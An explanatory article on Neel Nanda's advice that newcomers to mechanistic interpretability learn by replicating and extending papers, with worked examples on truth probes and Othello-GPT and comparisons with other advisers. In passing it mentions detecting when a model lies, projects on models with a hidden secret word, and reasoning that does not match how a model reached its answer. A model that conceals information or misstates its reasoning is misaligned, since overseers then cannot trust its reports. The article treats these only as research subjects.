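# Learning by Replicating Papers: Neel Nanda's Advice for New AI Safety Researchers

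## What does Neel Nanda tell newcomers to do?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work, using their internals. Many of its researchers come from AI safety, the field that tries to keep capable AI systems from causing harm. Much of their work concerns language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. In a typical experiment, a researcher loads a model, records its activations, changes some of them and checks how this affects the output.

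Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at the AI lab Google DeepMind. He joined without a doctorate, after earning a mathematics degree at Cambridge and working at the AI company Anthropic. He is also a mentor at MATS, a programme in which newcomers do AI safety research under an experienced researcher. He has worked with about 60 of them, according to MATS's page about him, *Neel Nanda*.

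In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda said he does this work because he finds it fun and because he expects computer programs to match or exceed human intelligence. Understanding what happens inside such programs might, for instance, help people detect when one is lying. He also thinks the field is unusually easy to enter alone. Most of his advice depends on the fact that someone who knows the basics can run a simple experiment on a small model within minutes, in a free online notebook.

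Neel Nanda asks newcomers to replicate a model, a set of techniques and the claims of a paper. People often summarize his advice as "replicate papers before attempting novel research", but that is stricter than anything in his guides and doesn't distinguish between the three things he wants newcomers to replicate.

### A model, the techniques, a paper

In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Neel Nanda and Jess Smith ask the reader to build a working GPT-2 by filling in a template notebook without copying and pasting. The notebook includes tests, so the reader can check the code along the way. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, but it is a transformer, the same basic architecture that most language models still use. Nanda estimates in *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* that the exercise takes two to eight hours. This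 is reimplementation, which means writing the code for a known model, method or experiment oneself instead of running existing code. Anyone who finishes it should know how the parts of a transformer fit together, but will not have checked a research finding.

Next come the standard techniques. In his September 2025 guide Nanda lists four as essential, and wants the newcomer to be able to code each of them on a simple model such as the smallest GPT-2:

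- Activation patching: copying activations from one run of the model into another, to find out which of them change the output.
- Linear probes: simple classifiers that try to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations.
- Sparse autoencoders: separate networks that break activations down into parts a person can more easily interpret. Newcomers need only use one, not train it.
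- Maximum activating examples: the texts on which some part of the model responds most strongly.

Nanda is fine with newcomers looking things up or getting help from a chatbot. He cares about whether they can explain the core of each technique correctly.

In one of his exercises, for example, the newcomer has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2, and records the activations at a middle layer. The newcomer then subtracts the average for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones to get a list of numbers called a "steering vector", *v*. While GPT-2 writes new text, the newcomer replaces each activation *h* at that layer with *h* + *cv*, where *c* sets the strength, and asks another language model to rate how happy the text is. The rating should go up. If it does not, *c* is one of the first things to check, because the effect depends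 heavily on it.

Only the work on a paper is replication in the usual sense, which means running a published experiment again, with the authors' code or one's own, to see whether the claimed result appears. The newcomer no longer has a set of tests and can only compare their result with the published one. Nanda nearly always pairs replication with an extension, in which the newcomer uses the replicated method to study a new question, such as whether the result holds in another model.

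### The early guides

Nanda published his first guides over about three months, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the dated index of posts on his website: the *Barebones Guide* on 24 October 2022, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* on 25 December 2022, and the *Quickstart Guide* on 31 January 2023. He added a walkthrough of a paper replication on 12 March 2023. Later that month he followed the same route himself, posting research that extended another paper's work on a network that plays the board game Othello.

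*Concrete Steps* matters most, and the *Barebones Guide* now opens with a note recommending it as a better starting point. In a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda said that the people he mentored at MATS spent much of their first month working through his getting-started guide.

*Concrete Steps* centres on Nanda's belief that learners should spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with the insides of models. He sees no sharp line between reading and research here, since engaging properly with a paper means testing its basic claims on the model it studies. He deliberately sets a low bar for the basics. For general machine learning, it is enough to write and train a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For the field's tools, learners should work through a set of tutorials and understand about 80% of the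 solutions.

After the basics Nanda offers three routes:

- Explore and build on a paper: run its experiments while reading it, try to replicate most of it, and carry on into the questions it leaves open.
- Work on a concrete problem: choose one from his own list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, preferably one with an easy rating.
- Read around the field: study a few important papers deeply, still writing code. A notebook that replicates some key claims is one of the products he suggests.

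He says these are options, "not a list to follow in order", and suggests that readers look at all of them and choose whichever appeals. The paper route is his default for anyone with no preference. He also recommends it to people who find the list of 200 problems overwhelming or uninteresting, because it is easier to get excited about a problem with some context. He advises anyone who feels stuck after several weeks on one route to try another for a few days.

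In his 2022 advice, Nanda singles out replication as the fallback for newcomers who are undecided about what to work on. Those who already have a problem in mind can go straight to it, though he warns that this is a less gentle introduction and that important original research is very hard as a first project without much mentoring. He therefore suggests making learning and enjoyment the explicit goal.

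### The guide of September 2025

Nanda's updated guide draws on far more teaching experience than *Concrete Steps* did. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, his call for applicants in the summer of 2025, he said he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers over the previous three years. Most of that work came after *Concrete Steps* appeared.

It is also more prescriptive. In place of three routes there are three stages, each with a time limit.

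| Stage | Length | What the newcomer does |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the ropes | At most one month | Linear algebra, coding a transformer, the core techniques, one software library, a broad skim of the literature |
| Mini-projects | One to five days each, for two to four weeks | Throwaway research, done to learn |
| Towards full projects | Sprints of one to two weeks | More ambitious research, with attention to choosing ideas and writing up results |

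The month is roughly 200 hours of full-time work, and people learning part-time can take longer. Nanda does not expect anyone to feel finished when it ends. He most wants to prevent newcomers from spending months on papers before writing any code, a mistake he sees especially among academic types. He still wants newcomers to read at least one paper carefully from beginning to end and to skim the rest.

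A full-time learner who keeps to these limits is doing research by the fifth week and moving towards full projects within about two months. Nanda does not expect the early projects to be good. He tells people that their first one was probably badly chosen and that they should move on once they stop learning from it, after spending at least an hour reviewing what went wrong. At the end of each sprint, too, the default is to switch to something else unless the project looks truly promising.

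Nanda's list of suggested mini-projects starts with "Replicate and Extend a Paper", which he calls "a classic for a reason". The other heading is "Play around with something interesting". One suggestion there is to take a set of models that have a secret word built into them and try to uncover it by as many methods as possible. Another is to take some prompts on which a model's written reasoning does not match how it reached its answer, and try to understand what is happening. These projects begin without a claim to test. Nanda tells newcomers to do some of them as well as replications, because the style is less familiar to most people and because working out what is going on often takes up more than half of a research project.

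### What changed and what did not

Nanda has consistently told newcomers to write code early, use small models, expect little of a first project, be ready to drop it, and keep doubting their own results. In 2022 he was already telling people to look for evidence against their explanation of a model's behaviour, and to try simple explanations before elaborate ones.

In 2022, Nanda recommended that undecided newcomers start with a project based on a paper. By 2025, this was one of two kinds of first project, and he expected newcomers to do both. He had also begun to sort research skills by how quickly learners get feedback on them, and to treat language models as an essential tool for learning.

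Nanda has broadened his definition of mechanistic interpretability. In the *Quickstart Guide* he defined it as reverse-engineering neural networks, much as a programmer might recover a program's source code from its compiled form. His 2025 definition includes any approach to understanding a model that uses its internals. This change goes along with his loss of faith in complete reverse engineering, and it affects which papers he would now have people build on.

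Nanda seems to have come to see rebuilding GPT-2 as more important, calling it "not essential to do fully" in the *Quickstart Guide* and "essential" in 2025. The change may only reflect his intended readers, since the guide was for people with a single weekend and the 2025 text was for people with a month.

### Does he say to replicate first?

For newcomers working alone, Nanda's advice is close to "learn by replicating papers". In *How I Think About My Research Process*, a 2025 post, he suggested that newcomers might begin by reproducing a paper and building on it, which he thought most useful for people without a mentor. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that people without a mentor can do unambitious projects, such as incremental improvements to papers or random ideas they don't mind giving up. In both pieces of advice, an existing paper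 makes up for the newcomer's lack of judgement in picking a good problem, so a newcomer whose mentor supplies the problem needs it less.

The summary does not hold as a rule about order. The clearest counterexample is the *Quickstart Guide*, which Nanda wrote for a weekend hackathon. Its instructions are to watch a video on transformers, skim some demonstration code, copy it into a notebook, find an open problem and "jump in", without replicating anything first. Some of the problems do build on published work, for instance by looking in other models for a mechanism that researchers had already found in one. The *Quickstart Guide* is limited evidence, because Nanda himself says that a weekend is too short for the proper prerequisites. But the 2025 guide was not written for a hackathon, and it does not put replication first either. In it, the newcomer replicates one key result, not necessarily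 a whole paper, and extends it within the same project of a few days.

The word "novel" is part of the trouble, because it can mean either research on a question nobody has answered yet or research that adds something worth publishing. Nanda wants newcomers to do the first kind within weeks and not to worry about the second until later. He says explicitly that novelty should not be a concern in the throwaway projects. The phrase "replicate before attempting novel research" doesn't distinguish between the two, and could lead a cautious reader to put off open-ended work that he would have them start in their second month. A fairer summary would be that newcomers should learn the basics quickly, start small research projects straight away, and begin from a published paper if they have nothing better to start from.

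The admissions task for Nanda's 2025 MATS stream reflects the same advice. He asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, after as much general study as they liked. They did not need experience, and five of the eight people in a recent cohort had very little in the field beforehand. He described the ideal application as one that "teaches me something new". A replication alone would rarely do that, though a good extension might.

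## How do you replicate a paper in order to learn from it?

A mini-project of one to five days leaves only enough time to reproduce one key result, look for flaws in it and explore one new question, so the choice of paper matters.

### Choosing the paper

Nanda's first criterion is that the paper should excite the reader. He suggests browsing introductions, reading lists or recorded walkthroughs until something appeals. He also recommends a paper that studies a small model, because a model too big for one GPU causes a lot of engineering trouble and slows every experiment. Released code and data also help, since editing a working notebook is much easier than starting from an empty one.

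He warns newcomers against papers that need a lot of computing power, such as those that train cross-layer transcoders (large extra networks built to stand in for parts of the model under study). He also warns against highly technical papers, such as *Sparse Feature Circuits*. A newcomer could use up the five days on either kind before seeing a first result.

Nanda's 2025 guide suggests three papers to start from:

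- *Refusal Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, about how chat models turn down harmful requests. It trains activation patching and steering vectors. Repeating it on a new model is easy because the same prompts will do, while applying the method to a concept other than refusal is harder.
- *Thought Anchors*, about which steps in a model's written reasoning matter for its answer. The newcomer can apply its methods to new types of prompts or try to improve them. It trains work with recent reasoning models and with calling models from code.
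- *The Geometry of Truth*, about whether a model's activations separate true statements from false ones. It trains probing, supervised learning and the making of datasets.

### From first reading to post-mortem

While reading, the newcomer loads the model the paper studied and tests the claims as they come up. Nanda says not to worry about doing this perfectly. A sensible first target is to reproduce one published number. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined several well-known probing results, and first reran one of the original probes to check the set-up. The rerun scored 0.218, close to the 0.219 in the original paper. After a match like that, a later surprising result is less likely to come from a bug. If the numbers do not match, one thing to check is the format of the text given to the model. Nanda points out that chat models expect particular formats, and that the wrong one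 may make a model only slightly worse, which is hard to notice.

For each technique, the newcomer asks why it should reveal anything about the model and where it would break. Activation patching can show that an activation matters on the prompts tested, but it may not matter on others. An accurate linear probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but the model may make no use of it. Nanda's questions for the reader include:

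- Which claims feel most suspicious?
- Which parts look cherry-picked?
- How does the evidence tell a true explanation of the model from a false one, and which pieces of it are weak?
- Which results seem specific to this model or task, and which should carry over to others?

The newcomer then writes a summary of the main ideas, the claims and their limitations, along with anything still confusing. Nanda suggests asking someone about the confusing parts, or emailing the authors if nobody else can help.

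His default extension is to check whether the claims hold in other models. It is best to change one thing at a time, because if the model and the data both change and the result disappears, the newcomer cannot tell which change was responsible. Before testing an idea of their own, they should set a timer for five minutes and list ways it could be false. If they have learned nothing after two hours, they should try another approach.

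The project ends with a post-mortem of at least an hour. The newcomer goes over what they tried, what worked, which mistakes they made, what they would do differently and how that should change the next project. The code may never be used again, so these lessons are most of what the newcomer takes away.

### A worked example: probing for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether language models have a "truth direction", a single direction in their activations that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. They studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, using 11 sets of true and false statements. Some sets were about cities ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), some were about the meanings of Spanish words, and some compared numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Other sets added "not" to the same statements or joined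 two of them.

They used activation patching to decide which activations to probe. They ran the model on a false statement about Chicago, copied in activations from a run where "Toronto" replaced "Chicago" and made the statement true, and measured how far the model's prediction moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Patching activations at the end of the statement, including the full stop, had a strong effect. They therefore used the activation at the full stop for the probes, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

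To build the simplest probe, the newcomer subtracts the average activation on false statements, *μ*⁻, from the average on true ones, *μ*⁺, which gives a direction, *d* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻. To score a new activation *h*, they multiply it by *d* entry by entry and add up the products, which gives *d* · *h*.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the true statements average (2, 1) and the false ones (0, 1), the direction is the difference, (2, 0). The point halfway between the averages is (1, 1), which scores 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, so 2 is the threshold. A new activation of (1.7, 0.4) scores 2 × 1.7 + 0 × 0.4 = 3.4, which is above 2, so the probe classifies the statement as true. The second number makes no difference, because it was the same on average for true and false statements.

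Marks and Tegmark centre their data, which means subtracting a dataset's average activation from every activation in it. The threshold then becomes 0. This step is easy to overlook, but it matters when the topic changes. If the true statements on a new topic average (0.5, 1) and the false ones (−1.5, 1), the direction is still right, but the averages score 1 and −3, so the probe would classify nearly everything as false with the old threshold of 2. Centring the new data fixes this problem.

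The probes often worked on topics they had not been trained on. The table gives the accuracy of the simple probe in four such tests, where guessing would get 50%. The wording-only column comes from Garg, who trained ordinary text classifiers on the same statements without using a language model.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | 13-billion model | 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
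| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Spanish words with "not" | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Cities with "not" | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are good evidence for a shared truth direction, since number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have almost nothing in common. A newcomer who replicated only those results would be too confident in that conclusion.

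### What a careful replicator checks

**Negated statements.** In the third row, the probe trained on plain city statements does much worse when the statements contain "not", and it does worse on the larger model than on the smaller one. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the probe may partly detect something like "close association", since Paris and France go together whether or not the statement about them is true.

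A small example shows how this could happen. Let the first number in an activation stand for truth and the second for association. Plain true statements sit at (1, 1) and plain false ones at (−1, −1), so the direction is (2, 2). With "not" added, true statements ("Paris is not in China") sit at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). Both score 0, so the probe can't tell them apart. If association were the stronger signal, the probe would label the negated statements backwards. Training on both kinds together gives averages of (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. The direction is then (2, 0), because association cancels out. Marks and Tegmark found that adding the opposite statements to the training data improved the probes' accuracy on other datasets.

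**New topics and simple wording.** A high score on held-out statements from the training topic may be weak evidence that a probe detects truth. When Garg trained and tested a text classifier on "larger than" statements, it reached 99%, because a sentence that begins with "ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, it got every statement wrong. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe scored 7% on the same test, which suggests that it had also learned something about numbers rather than truth. The text classifier needs only the statements and their labels, so a newcomer can run this check on a laptop before loading any model.

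Language models learn to predict text, and true statements are often more predictable than false ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a statement's probability correlated with its truth at 0.95 for the Spanish words, where 1 would be a perfect match, but at −0.89 for the negated Spanish words. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most likely country, which makes the statement false.

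Marks and Tegmark therefore trained another probe on text that was neither true nor false, only likely or unlikely. It did well on the plain Spanish words but worse than chance on some sets where likely statements tend to be false. Their truth probes did well on both, so likelihood alone cannot explain the results. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest one reason why a model trained to predict text might keep track of truth. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, doing so helps the model predict what comes next. They showed this in a one-layer toy model and found a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

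To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, Marks and Tegmark also added it to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones, then checked whether the model changed its label. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as a true one, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the simple probe trained on statements about cities with and without "not" scored 0.85 for turning false to true and 0.97 for turning true to false. Logistic regression, a more common way to train a probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52 with the same data. But the direction from likely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54, which they could not explain. Changing the model's answers is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents truth. Trying to explain this result would make a reasonable extension.

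### The same probes on newer models

Nanda suggests repeating the work on a more modern model, and others have since done much of this. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) ran the city statements through four Llama and Gemma models with two to nine billion weights. It measured how often the probe scores a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe always scores the false statement higher.

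The result depended heavily on the layer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements it scored close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, but by the middle layers it did well on both kinds, so two newcomers who each tested one layer could honestly report opposite results if they chose different layers.

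Poulis and colleagues also found tasks on which the probes did poorly. One was counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact gave a probe direction almost at right angles to the original one.

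Researchers disagree about how to interpret such failures. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that failure on negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have a general truth direction as well as narrower ones for particular domains, which would explain why some probes carry over well and others fail badly. In their experiments, the narrower directions worked better for changing a model's behaviour. The evidence therefore best supports the limited claim that a direction found at a suitable layer can separate simple true and false factual statements across quite different topics.

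A newcomer who only reran the city statements today would learn how to build a probe but find little new. Poulis and colleagues leave open whether their results hold in larger models and in reasoning models, and testing either would be a natural extension.

### When checking a result becomes research: Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, not the board or the rules, yet the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

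Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the network keeps track of the board. They trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7%. When the researchers used the nonlinear probes to edit the activations, the network's predictions changed to fit the edited board. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

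Nanda believed the first part and doubted the second. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a post from March 2023, he explains that a powerful enough probe can work out the board from simpler information, so its success is weak evidence of how the network stores the board. The answer also mattered a lot to him because much of his approach assumes that networks represent features as directions. The question was still open, and Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

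The original team had released the network, the data and the code. Nanda began by playing Othello against a computer for up to an hour, since he had never learned the game. He then took two games that differed only in the last move and patched activations between them. Patching one neuron alone restored 75% of the difference he was measuring. He looked at the positions where that neuron was most active and saw that it responded to opposite colours on two particular squares, black and white on some turns and white and black on others.

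This gave him the idea that the network, which predicts moves for both players, tracks "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Suppose it stores +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. A black disc is then +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and a white disc is the reverse, so both average to 0. A linear probe trained on all turns together therefore can't tell black from white, but a nonlinear probe can, by combining the stored value with whose turn it is.

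Nanda tested this by training linear probes on odd and even moves separately, and they were almost perfect. The main results took him about 20 hours. He then worked with Andrew Lee and Wattenberg on a more careful version. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the probes on the same network:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
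|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

They could also edit the board by adding a direction to the activations. After they flipped a disc this way, the network's predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the original team's more complicated method and 2.72 with no edit.

Later work supports the change of labels. Garg built a classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores all flips, and it got 80% of squares right. That is better than the linear probe for black and white, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 99%, far more than placement alone can explain. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and concluded that all of them learn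 the board layout.

Nanda's project started from a published claim that looked suspicious to him, materials that anyone could download, and a test he could run in a weekend. A newcomer can start the same way but should not expect the same result, because Nanda already had experience reverse-engineering networks and used software he had written himself. He also says that he was probably lucky, and that beginners who work this fast can easily fool themselves.

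## Why should replication build skill and judgement, and who agrees?

Nanda could test his suspicion about Othello-GPT in a weekend because he had already learned to run such experiments quickly. His advice on how newcomers can learn to do the same assumes that people learn by trying something, seeing how it went and adjusting, so they learn fastest when they get feedback quickly. Research is awkward to learn this way because the results of some decisions are clear within minutes, while others take months.

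### Fast skills first

In his 2025 guide, Nanda sorts research skills by their feedback loops, meaning the time between making a decision and learning whether it was good. The last two columns below are illustrative and show one plausible time for each group and how many rounds of practice would fit into four weeks of full-time work.

| Feedback loop | Skills | Example | Rounds in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
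| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result | 30 minutes | 320 |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results | 2 days | 10 |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to give up on a direction; recognising a bad idea early | 2 weeks | 2 |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas | 3 months | 0 |

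Nanda tells newcomers to learn the skills in roughly this order, though the groups overlap a little. Debugging is a fast skill, for instance, but it takes much longer to learn to notice a subtle bug or a result that only seems to support the claim.

Every project starts with an idea, but having good ideas is the slowest skill to learn. Nanda suggests that newcomers "cheat" by taking an idea from a mentor or making a small extension to a published paper. A paper also comes with a method and an expected answer. Nanda says less about the expected answer, but it matters for the same reason. A newcomer who repeats a published experiment and gets the wrong number knows straight away that something needs explaining, whereas a strange number on a new question could be a discovery or a bug, and they may not find out which for weeks.

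In *PhD or programming?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who taught himself machine learning in 2018. He and a housemate had written their own version of a standard algorithm that learns to play Atari games, and it scored well below the version OpenAI had released. When they compared the two, they found small differences in how the programs prepared the game's images, which affected the score more than the bugs they had fixed. Without OpenAI's score, they might have thought their version was finished.

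### What research taste is and how people get it

Nanda uses "research taste" for the intuitions and judgement behind any open-ended research decision. Choosing a problem is the best-known example, but he also includes deciding which odd result to follow up, which experiment would separate two explanations, and which finding is worth telling people about. He divides taste into four parts:

- Intuition: the quick feeling that an idea is promising or that a result looks wrong.
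- A conceptual framework: enough knowledge of models and techniques to explain that feeling or overrule it.
- The strategic picture: knowing which problems matter and what people have already tried.
- Conviction: enough belief in a direction to keep going after setbacks.

He is wary of conviction, because people usually become confident in their ideas well before the ideas are any good. He often mentors people who start out too attached to a flawed idea, and finds that seeing a few exciting ideas fail helps them.

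Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network at the start of training, which performs badly and needs many varied examples. Taste comes slowly, in Nanda's account, because a research project may take months to yield one example. A learner can look for more examples or learn more from each one. To learn more from each, Nanda suggests writing down a prediction before an experiment and asking afterwards whether the outcome came from luck, execution or judgement.

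Nanda mainly recommends mentors as a source of extra examples. A mentor can judge a decision long before the research would show whether it was right, which gives the newcomer something like labelled data, the examples with known answers used in machine learning. Suppose a newcomer lists 20 project ideas. Testing each for a month would take 20 months, but a mentor can rate them all in one meeting. Nanda advises newcomers to rate the ideas privately first, then ask about the biggest disagreements. For ordinary meetings, he similarly advises them to guess what the mentor will say, compare the guess with the answer, and repeat the mentor's reasoning back until the mentor agrees they have it right.

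These labels are opinions, though, and Nanda admits that many mentors are not great researchers. A whole field can also mislead a newcomer. *Two rules for good research taste* recounts how its author, drawn by the difficult mathematics, spent years mastering Bayesian machine learning before understanding why it would never work. The author felt that the senior people must have known and had not said so. The essay describes taste as knowledge that nobody can pass on effectively without direct experience.

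Papers are the other source. Nanda suggests reading the introduction, stopping to predict the methods and main results, and then reading on to see what the authors did differently and why. For example, a reader of *The Geometry of Truth* might predict that a probe trained on plain city statements would classify statements containing "not" more accurately in the larger model. It was less accurate there, and working out why teaches more than reading the result. Studying papers this way gives the reader far more examples than their own projects could, but the sample is biased because researchers mostly publish what worked, and Nanda warns that many papers are flawed or false.

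Very little of this is about replication. Nanda claims that taste comes from making research decisions and seeing how they turn out, but in a pure replication the authors have already chosen the question, the model and the main experiment. The newcomer decides what to do when their results don't match the paper's, and only starts making larger choices in the extension. Nanda does recommend rerunning other people's experiments to practise one kind of judgement, spotting results that don't support the conclusion. His argument is therefore a good case for replication as practice in running and questioning experiments. There is less support for the idea that it teaches people to choose problems, which depends on the predictions, the extension and the review afterwards.

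### Other advisers

People in AI safety were recommending reimplementation years before Nanda's guides. Much of the early advice was about deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a reward, such as points in a game. In *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* (2018), Joshua Achiam, then a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, tells newcomers to write the shortest correct version of as many core algorithms as they can, starting with the simplest. His main reason is that broken code in this field usually fails silently, meaning the program runs without errors but the agent never learns. Sometimes the only way to find the mistake is to know exactly what each line should do. For fast feedback, he suggests debugging on toy tasks that run in less than five minutes.

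Achiam thinks reimplementing a method shows people where it is brittle, which gives them ideas for improving it. Nanda mostly leaves out this connection. Achiam considers such improvements the most accessible kind of first project, and says they can take just a few months. The risk is that the improvement doesn't work and the researcher has no clear next step.

Ziegler had left a doctorate at Stanford after two weeks and wanted to join OpenAI's safety team, so he practised what its engineers did all day. According to 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), he spent about six weeks on this full-time. He and his housemate read 20 to 30 papers, spending roughly two hours on each, including discussion, and implemented a handful of algorithms. He got the job, though he later wished he had spent a little more time on the mathematics. Catherine Olsson, who wrote the guide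 while an engineer at Google Brain, tells readers that they don't need to do novel research at this stage.

Olsson also likes concrete targets. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, she suggests replacing "learn reinforcement learning" with "implement this algorithm on Atari", because people can tell whether they have done the second. But she warns that people can get stuck reimplementing a paper when they can't see the intermediate steps, and recommends a structured course for them. She has learned more from going through released code line by line than from papers, which often leave out a detail that made the method work. *Challenges of Spinning Up* (2023) describes following Achiam's curriculum and eventually matching the published benchmarks. It similarly concludes that looking at reference code sooner would have been better than staying stuck for long periods.

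*Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019) recommends spending about a month replicating a single paper. It says a replication helps a CV but is not otherwise of great interest. Gabriel Mukobi's *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* recommends the most replication. The sixth of its seven levels is to reimplement the key contribution of at least five papers, and the seventh is to do original experiments. Mukobi had talked to people at most of the organisations doing experimental safety work, including Anthropic and DeepMind, and they all told him that implementing a recent paper efficiently was a sign of a strong candidate and good practice for the work.

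| Adviser | Suggested amount | Where original research comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Achiam | As many core algorithms as possible, starting with five, each at most a few hundred lines of code | Once the basics feel reasonably comfortable |
| Olsson, for 80,000 Hours | A few foundational algorithms, as part of at least 200 hours of practice | Not needed for an engineering job |
| Carey | One paper, in about a month | The aim is an engineering job |
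| Mukobi | Five or more papers, in 100 to 200 hours or more | At the next level |
| Nanda | One key result, in a project of one to five days | In the same project |

The advice to replicate papers before attempting novel research therefore fits Mukobi's guide better than Nanda's. At Mukobi's rough rate of 100 to 200 hours a level, people start original experiments after 600 to 1,200 hours. Nanda assumes people already know programming and machine learning, but even without the levels on those subjects, Mukobi's guide takes 400 to 800 hours to reach original experiments, compared with about 200 for Nanda's. Mukobi was not yet a research engineer when he wrote the guide, and he calls the division into levels "kind of fake" and encourages people to move between them.

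Some of the gap comes from differences between the fields. Reinforcement learning experiments require training a system, which can take days, while most interpretability experiments start from a finished model. Mukobi makes this point himself in the comments on his guide, where a reader had quoted a recruitment post in which DeepMind said it would probably want to interview anyone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in "a few hundred hours". If the benefit of replication comes from quick feedback, researchers in a field with quicker experiments should need less replication.

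In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Matthew Rahtz (2018) describes how slow a replication can be. He reproduced a well-known paper in which an agent learns what people prefer from their comparisons of short clips of its behaviour. The project took eight months and cost about $850 in computing. Because each run took hours, he became more productive once he ran fewer experiments and thought harder about each one.

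Rahtz had hoped to become a better researcher. He became much better at writing and debugging machine learning code, but did not feel he had improved noticeably at research, which he thought depended more on finding good ideas. He suspected that reading influential papers and writing critiques of them would have been better for that. He suggests that anyone who wants to improve at both find an interesting paper with clean code and extend it, which is close to what Nanda now recommends. This is only one person's experience, but it fits the feedback-loop argument well, because he practised debugging for eight months but chose a project only once.

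In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, advises most people to choose a goal and work on whatever stands in its way, rather than follow the literature in search of improvements. He argues that a researcher who looks for improvements to recent papers is likely to have the same ideas as everyone else who read them, while working towards a goal leads to questions that others are not asking. Schulman still tells people early in their careers to reimplement methods from their favourite papers, so he values the exercise but disagrees with Nanda about where the research question should come from. Nanda would presumably reply that beginners often choose their first goal badly, and that they lose little by spending a few days on someone else's question.

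### What studies of learning add

These advisers describe what worked for them and the people they know. None of them compared people who replicated papers with similar people who did something else. Education researchers have made such comparisons, mostly for simpler skills.

*Learning Is Not a Spectator Sport* (Koedinger, Kim and colleagues, 2015) studied an online psychology course that offered videos, text and interactive exercises. Students who did more exercises learned more. The researchers estimated that increasing the exercises done had more than six times the benefit of the same relative increase in watching or reading. The students chose how to spend their time, so keener students may have both done more exercises and learned more, although the researchers used statistical methods to look for a causal effect. The result supports Nanda's advice to write code while reading. It has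 little bearing on taste, because the exercises had known answers and gave immediate feedback.

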